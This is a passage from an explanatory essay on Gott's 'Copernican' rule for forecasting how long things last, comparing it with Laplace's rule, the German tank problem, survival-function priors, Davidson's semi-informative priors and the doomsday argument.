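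Sevilla and Erdil's formula also covers events that recur. Chile's last earthquake of magnitude 8 or more was in 2015, which they round to seven years before they wrote. From that date alone, the chance of none in the following 7.5 years is 7/14.5, or 48%, the same as under Gott's rule. Adding the earthquakes of 2010 and 2014 gives two further events in the 12 years since the first, and the 1/λ prior no longer needs a virtual success. The chance becomes (12/19.5)², or 38%, compared with 24% from Laplace's rule with monthly trials. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, the 1/λ prior gives 44% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 40%. The choice of prior matters much less once there are several events to learn from, which a forecast from a single age never has. Sevilla and Erdil also warn against using their rule to forecast over a period much longer than the record. Where background information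 is available, they prefer a prior built from it, as the researcher Tom Davidson has proposed.

### A lower bound without a prior

In *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, Pisaturo (2009) calls Gott's arguments flawed and contradictory, but finds one of his conclusions plausible and "mathematically equivalent" to the rule of succession. The two rules agree exactly only in the limit of arbitrarily short trials. If something has lasted one decade and that decade counts as a single trial, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that it will last another, while Gott's gives 1/2. Because the equivalence is only between formulas, it doesn't support the Copernican premise, which Laplace's derivation doesn't use.

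Dividing time finely enough makes the unit irrelevant, but one still has to decide what to count, and Bostrom's comparison of births with years shows how much depends on that choice. Pisaturo claims to have found an objective standard for it. He also thinks the doomsday argument confuses future duration with total duration. Someone who estimates how much longer humanity will last has normally already considered its present age, so they shouldn't use that estimate as a prior for T and then update on the age again.

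Pisaturo's alternative builds on the work of the statisticians Bruce Hill and Frank Coolen on nonparametric predictive inference. It replaces the prior with an assumption about order. Suppose a sea wall of unknown strength has stood for n years and will fall in the first year whose worst storm exceeds that strength. If the worst storm of the past n years and the next m years is equally likely to come in any of those years, it has already happened with probability n/(n+m). In that case the wall has withstood it and will survive the next m years. If the worst storm is still to come, the wall may or may not survive, so its chance of surviving is at least n/(n+m) and could be as high as 1.

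With m = Yn, the lower bound is 1/(1+Y), so Gott's figure is a worst case for survival rather than a best estimate. The time-division problem also disappears, because one decade out of two and ten years out of twenty both give 1/2. But the bound holds only under the factual assumptions that storms aren't getting worse and the wall isn't weakening. Since the upper bound is 1, this kind of reasoning doesn't support Gott's claim that a process will probably end within 39 times its present age.

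### Tramcars and tanks

A puzzle about counting is even closer to Gott's rule. Jeffreys (1948), in *Theory of Probability*, says he heard it from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman. A traveller changes trains in a foreign town he has only just heard of, and the first thing he sees is a tramcar numbered 100. How many tramcars does the town have, if it numbers them from 1 upwards?

Jeffreys rejects a uniform prior because the number of tramcars, N, has no apparent upper limit, and takes a prior proportional to 1/N instead. If the traveller is equally likely to see any of the tramcars, each number has probability 1/N. When the observed number m is fairly large, the posterior is roughly proportional to 1/N² for N of at least m, and the chance that N exceeds x is about m/x. If m is 100, there is about an even chance that the town has no more than 200 tramcars. Setting x = (1+Y)·m gives Gott's rule,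 with the same prior that Buch suggested in 1994. Jeffreys adds that people who ask him the question usually feel that 2m is special but can't say why.

*German Tanks, Traffic Wardens, and the End of the World*, a cosmologist's blog post, applies the German tank problem to a traffic warden numbered 347. When the cosmologist posed the problem to an audience of astronomers, most of them denied that one could infer anything except that there are at least 347 wardens. The post starts from an effectively uniform prior and concludes that about twice 347 is a reasonable best guess. But with a uniform prior that stops at 100,000 wardens, the probability of 694 or fewer is only 12%, and the median is about 5,900. A median of twice the observed number requires Jeffreys's prior.

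*A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) reports that in 1942 Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason discussed the same question, applied to taxicabs, in a Washington restaurant. The following year, British and American economic intelligence used serial numbers to estimate German tank production. German manufacturers marked tank chassis, engines and gearboxes with serial numbers, which the Allies collected from captured tanks and records. For August 1942, conventional intelligence estimated production at 1,550 tanks, the serial numbers gave an estimate of 327, and German records later showed 342.

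In the textbook version, Germany has N tanks numbered from 1 to N, and the Allies capture k of them, each tank being equally likely. The likelihood of any particular sequence of serial numbers is 1/[N(N−1)…(N−k+1)], provided that N is at least as large as the highest number, m. Simon shows that only k and m affect the posterior, so the other serial numbers add nothing. When N is much larger than k, the likelihood is close to 1/N^k. Multiplying by a 1/N prior and treating N as continuous gives

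P(N > x) = (m/x)^k, for x ≥ m

Gott's rule is the case k = 1, where only one tank has been observed. With five tanks, the chance that the total N is more than twice the highest observed number, m, is 1/32. If m is 100, the median for N is 115 and the 95% upper limit is 182. For a single tank numbered 100, the median is 200 and the limit is 2,000. Leo Goodman's standard non-Bayesian estimate, m + m/k − 1, gives 119 for the five tanks and 199 for the single one.

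The prior matters far less with five tanks. The table gives the chance that N is more than twice the highest serial number.

| Prior for N | One tank | Five tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Even, no upper limit | no forecast | 6.3% |
| 1/N | 50% | 3.1% |
| 1/N² | 25% | 1.6% |

### Where tanks and durations differ

The psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) cite Gott and Jeffreys together as examples of one problem, estimating an upper limit from a sample drawn below it. The formulas support this grouping, but the sampling differs.

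Length bias does have a counterpart in the tank problem. *The German Tank Problem Revisited* (2012), a post on another blog, reports Brendon Brewer's remark that the more tanks there are, the likelier one is to see a tank. If the chance of seeing a single tank is proportional to N, this cancels the 1/N in the likelihood, just as T cancels in Caves's calculation. But the cancellation for tanks depends on knowing something about the capture rate. Let c be the chance of capturing any given tank. The probability of capturing one particular set of k tanks and missing all the others is c^k·(1−c)^(N−k). Averaging this over a prior proportional to 1/c, which represents having no idea of the scale of c, restores the usual likelihood, 1/[N(N−1)…(N−k+1)], up to a constant factor. An army that doesn't know its capture rate can't tell whether it captured many tanks because the fleet is large or because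 the rate is high.

A more serious difference is that each captured tank is a separate draw, but repeated looks at one process, as with the geyser, involve only one random arrival. If someone sees the Berlin Wall at ages 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the tank formula with k = 5 and m = 12 would give the Wall a 1/32 chance of reaching 24, whereas Gott's rule gives it 1/2. However long the observer keeps watching, k stays at 1, so the forecast never becomes more precise relative to the Wall's age. Asking five independent tourists in 1969 wouldn't help, because none of them could have visited later.

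The tanks, by contrast, already existed when the Allies took their sample. The highest-numbered tank could be on the battlefield along with the first, and intelligence officers could investigate whether the German army was holding back its newest tanks. A visitor in 1969 could not have seen the Wall as it was in 1985. Serial numbers captured in 1942 show how many tanks Germany had built by then, but not directly how many it would ever build. To forecast the final total, the Allies would have had to make Gott's assumption that 1942 was a random point in the whole production run, which the wartime estimates didn't test.

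## What changes when something is known about lifetimes

Gott recommends his rule for cases in which prior information is weak. But people know something about how long most things last, and a forecast should use what they know. Caves gives the general formula. If S(T) is the survival function for all things of a kind, the chance that one of age t_p lasts at least Y·t_p longer is

P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = S((1+Y)·t_p) / S(t_p)

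Gott's rule is the case in which the survival function S(T) is proportional to 1/T. Under other survival functions, the time something is likely to have left may not depend on its age, or may shrink as it gets older.

### Atoms, people and marriages

Caves considers an excited atom with a mean life of 20 minutes that has already lasted 15. Another hour is four times its present age, so Gott's rule gives it a 20% chance of lasting that long. The atom's probability of surviving to age T minutes is e^(−T/20), so its chance of lasting another hour is actually e^(−75/20)/e^(−15/20) = e^(−3), or about 5%. The present age cancels, so the chance is the same for an atom of any age. Gott's rule gives 1.6% when the atom is a minute old and 50% when it is an hour old, and agrees with the correct figure only at an age of about three minutes.

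Adults have less time left as they get older, but Gott's rule gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-two chance of reaching 100 and a one-in-three chance of reaching 150. It also overstates the risk of death for the very young, giving a month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying within a day. Gott nevertheless applied the rule to himself in May 1993, at the age of 46.3, and predicted with 95% confidence that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years. He was almost certain to be right, but the same rule gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

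Gott tells readers not to use the rule at a friend's wedding, because the guests are there to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland agree, but they think the rule fails because the guests know they are at the beginning, not simply because the moment is special. The guests would see a one-minute-old marriage however long it was going to last, so its age is no evidence about its total duration. By contrast, suppose a park ranger takes you to see a geyser at the one moment in its run when it shoots purple liquid. If you have no idea whether that moment comes early or late, the geyser's age is as informative as it would be on any other visit.

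Someone who by chance meets a couple married one minute ago still shouldn't use the rule, which would give the marriage an even chance of ending within the next minute. Here the objection is to the prior, because we know that hardly any marriage ends so soon. Monton and Kierland still expect a couple who have been married for years to stay together longer than a couple who have been married for weeks. They call this a "Gott-like shift", in which greater age makes a longer future more likely, though not by the amount that Gott's rule gives. In an "anti-Gott-like shift", greater age makes a longer future less likely, as it does for people past infancy.

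The upper limit that Monton and Kierland expect in most real priors is enough to produce both kinds of shift. Suppose that no marriage lasts more than 80 years and that the prior is 1/T up to that point. With the random-position likelihood, a marriage that has lasted t_p years has a median time remaining of t_p·(80 − t_p)/(80 + t_p) years. This is 7.8 years for a marriage of 10 years, 13.6 for one of 30 and 8.6 for one of 60. The median rises until about the thirty-third year, which is a Gott-like shift, and falls after that, which is an anti-Gott-like shift.

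### A time scale for *Nature*

No mortality table exists for scientific journals, but Caves thinks that one can still identify a time scale. The people who run a journal and are loyal to it are replaced over roughly a human lifetime, which he takes to be 60 years. He proposes a hazard rate of

λ(T) = (1/T)·(T/60)^β

With β = 0 this is 1/T, the hazard rate behind Gott's rule. With β = 1 it is a constant 1/60 per year, so age is irrelevant, as it is for the atom. Values in between let a long record count in a journal's favour, but by less than under Gott's rule. Adding up the hazard from the present age onwards gives

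P(t_f ≥ Y·t_p) = exp[−(t_p/60)^β · ((1+Y)^β − 1)/β]

*Nature* was 123 years old in 1993. The table gives its chance of lasting various further periods.

| Further years after 1993 | Gott's rule (β = 0) | β = 1/2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.129 |
| 492 | 0.2 | 0.029 | 0.0003 |
| 1,107 | 0.1 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

Caves doesn't insist on these values, and the 60 years is a rough guess, not based on records of journals. *Nature* has survived the 33 years since, but that hardly helps to choose between the columns, which put the probability of its doing so at 79%, 70% and 58%. The columns differ much more over centuries, where Caves sees in Gott's rule "a great deal of faith in the durability of human institutions".

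Sometimes a time scale is easy to find. Any baseball fan, for example, could say how many clubs compete for the World Series. In *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*, the science writer Glanz (2000) recalls asking Gott in 1996 when the Chicago White Sox, who had not won the Series since 1917, would win it again. Gott gave a 95% chance that they would fail for the next two years but win before 5077. They won in 2005. Gott's rule gives a 10% chance of a win by then, whereas treating 30 clubs as equally likely to win each year gives 26%. One title is little evidence for either figure.

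### The dog wager

Caves also offered Gott a bet. In December 1999 he had a notary certify a list of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, Gott would win $2,000 if it lived to twice its age at the time and lose $1,000 if it did not. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doubling its age, so his expected gain was $500 a dog, or $3,000 in all. He would have lost money overall only if five or more of the dogs had failed to double their age, which under the rule had a probability of 7/64, or 11%.

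Gott declined, and Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets." He called the bet biased, said his rule works for a dog picked at random from the list, and expected his 95% intervals to hold for about 95% of the 24 dogs. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners, found that all six dogs had died, and reported that he would have won every bet.

Gott's defence is right about a dog of unknown age. The same kind of test also works well for the 44 New York shows that were running when his 1993 article appeared. By the start of 2002, 38 of them had closed. According to the counts Sober reports, 20 of these had been in the first half of their run when the article appeared and 18 in the second. But Caves selected the six dogs by age alone. If a dog of any known age had an even chance of living to twice that age, selecting the oldest could not have biased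 the bet. A better defence would have been that the rule is for cases where information is weak, since most people know that dogs seldom live to 20, but this would also rule out many of Gott's published forecasts.

### Starting from comparable cases

Sometimes we have no mortality table but know roughly how long similar things have lasted. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, adapts Laplace's rule of succession to such cases. His main objection to the original rule is that it gives too high a probability to events that have never happened. If each year counts as a trial, the rule starts by giving any event a 50% chance of happening in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. A newly finished office tower would have an even chance of collapsing in its first year. Later observations lower the estimate, but it remains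 too high because it started too high.

Davidson's remedy is to set the first-trial probability from comparable cases. Call this probability 1/N. After n trials without the event, the chance that it happens on the next trial is

1/(N + n/v)

where v is the number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly the estimate falls. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1. In an example with invented figures, Davidson supposes that a quarter of comparable research problems yield within 20 years. With v = 1, the first-trial probability is then 1/61. After 64 years without a solution, the chance for the next year is 1/125, compared with 1/66 under Laplace's rule.

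The method amounts to adding a time scale to the 1/T² prior. With v = 1 and very short trials, the prior for total duration becomes proportional to 1/(T+c)², where c is the time by which half of comparable things have ended. Unlike 1/T², this prior has a finite total weight. The chance of lasting at least Y·t_p longer is

(t_p + c) / ((1+Y)·t_p + c)

If half of all walls like the Berlin Wall fall within 50 years, an eight-year-old wall has an 88% chance of doubling its age, instead of the 50% that Gott's rule gives. A 500-year-old wall has a 52% chance. Gott's rule is therefore a good approximation once something has lasted much longer than similar things usually do. The length of a trial also stops mattering, because 50 years is the same span whether one counts it in months or years.

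Davidson applied the method to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. In 2021 he put the chance of its arrival by 2036 at about 8%, compared with 20% under Laplace's rule. He deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers had come. Choosing the comparable cases takes judgement, and he thinks others could reasonably arrive at a first-trial probability at least three times higher or lower than his.

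### What people predict

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, tested whether people adjust their forecasts to the kind of thing they are forecasting. They gave short questions to two groups of undergraduates, of 208 and 142. A typical question described a cake that had been in the oven for 35 minutes and asked how long it would need in total. The questions covered nine subjects, and each student answered one question on each of five subjects. The current age or amount given in a question varied from student to student.

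For most of the topics, the psychologists used real records, such as the takings of 5,302 films, as the prior. They combined this prior with the random-position likelihood and took the median of the posterior as the best guess. The best guess depends on the shape of the prior.

| Shape of the prior | Examples | Best guess for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | life spans, film running times | near the average at first, then slightly above the present age |
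| Power law | film takings, lengths of poems | a fixed multiple of the amount so far |
| Erlang (an early peak, then an exponential tail) | terms in the US House of Representatives, pharaohs' reigns | the time so far plus a constant |

The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the best guesses for life spans, film running times, film takings, poems and terms in the House, and close to them for cakes. For a film that had taken $40 million so far, the best guess for the total was about $60 million. Under a 1/T prior, the best guess would always be double the figure given, so a man of 75 would be expected to live to 150. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people don't use one uninformative prior for everything.

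The students overestimated the pharaohs' reigns. The records imply adding about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already reigned. But when the psychologists asked 35 other undergraduates for a typical reign, the median answer was 30 years, which implies adding about 12. A prior based on that answer closely matched the original forecasts, so the students' prior seems to have had the right shape but the wrong average. For time spent on hold to a box office, the psychologists had no agreed distribution to compare with. They dropped the answers about marriages because 52% of the students said the marriage would last "forever".

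The study is good evidence that people use what they know about different kinds of things, but weaker evidence that their forecasts are optimal. It compares group medians, which can be accurate even if each student has a poor idea of the distribution. Its best guesses also leave out length bias, although the priors come from general records rather than from things people happened to come across while they were in progress. Including it changes the best guesses for life spans by only a few years, but it could matter a great deal for films. If the chance of hearing of a film is proportional to its final takings, the best guess for one that has taken $40 million so far is about $106 million rather than $60 million.

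This kind of knowledge may also explain some of the intuitive appeal of Gott's rule. Gott points out that five of the Seven Wonders still stood when the list was drawn up, and that only the oldest, the pyramids, survives today. Monton and Kierland reply that we may find this persuasive because we infer that the pyramids are very solidly built, and solid buildings last. That inference depends on knowledge about buildings, which the 1/T prior leaves out. They accept that such background knowledge may partly explain our reaction to their geyser example as well.

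### Human survival

Gott has defended applying his rule to humanity by arguing that we know of only one human race and so have no actuarial data. In his 1993 article he said his forecast was arguably the best available without data on other intelligent species. Sober, who wants data before any forecast, replies that biologists do have information about how long many species last. He cites the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in 1973 that, within various groups of organisms, the chance that a genus or family dies out doesn't depend on its age. Gott's rule, by contrast, implies that older species will probably outlast younger ones. Sober concedes that Van Valen studied genera and families rather than species.

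If mammal species die out at a constant rate and last 2 million years on average, a species has a 90% chance of surviving another 200,000 years, whatever its age. Gott's rule gives humans a 50% chance. The chance of human extinction within 5,100 years, the lower end of Gott's interval, is 2.5% under his rule and about 0.25% under the constant rate.

No other mammal has built nuclear weapons or could deflect an asteroid. This may make other mammals a poor guide to human survival, but it is also relevant information. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom imagines someone forecasting how long Stonehenge will last who belongs to a group planning to blow it up that night. That person would be foolish to use only the monument's age. Bostrom argues that Gott must restrict his method to cases without other relevant information, and that human survival isn't one of them. Gott's defence shows that the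 data on humanity are poor, which is a reason to use a wide prior but not to ignore the data.

The Carter–Leslie doomsday argument, named after John Leslie and the physicist Brandon Carter, does start from what we know. It treats your place in the order of all human births as random, and uses that to revise whatever prior you already had. Bostrom illustrates it with two hypotheses, that there will be 200 billion humans in total or that there will be 200 trillion. Suppose that the evidence about particular dangers gives the smaller total a probability of 5%, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. About 60 billion people have been born so far. Under the random-position assumption, any given place in the order has a probability of 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The odds are therefore multiplied by 1,000:

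(1/19) × 1,000 = 1,000/19

The probability of the smaller total rises from 5% to 98%. Accounting for length bias cancels this increase. If a history with 1,000 times as many people is 1,000 times as likely to include you, the probability stays at 5%. Applying length bias to humanity requires the self-indication assumption, which is disputed.

Gott's rule doesn't take the 5% into account. Applied to births, it gives a 70% chance (1 − 60/200) that the total won't exceed 200 billion, whatever the evidence about particular dangers. In Leslie's version, a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 for the smaller total would rise to about 50%. His argument always raises the probability of an early end, which Gott's rule need not do. Leslie also hopes that his argument will persuade people to reduce the dangers, which would lower both the prior probability of an early end and the final estimate.

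Sober would keep the 5% unchanged for a different reason. He argues that an urn is a good model only where some chance process resembles a draw from it, and that no process assigned people their places in history at random. He also suggests testing Leslie's assumption on organisations. If it held for them, then among surviving organisations of the same age, those a person joined earlier in life should tend to disappear sooner. Sober joined the American Numismatic Association as a child and the American Philosophical Association much later, and he sees no reason to expect the Numismatic Association to disappear first. He did not collect data, although the test would be easy to run.
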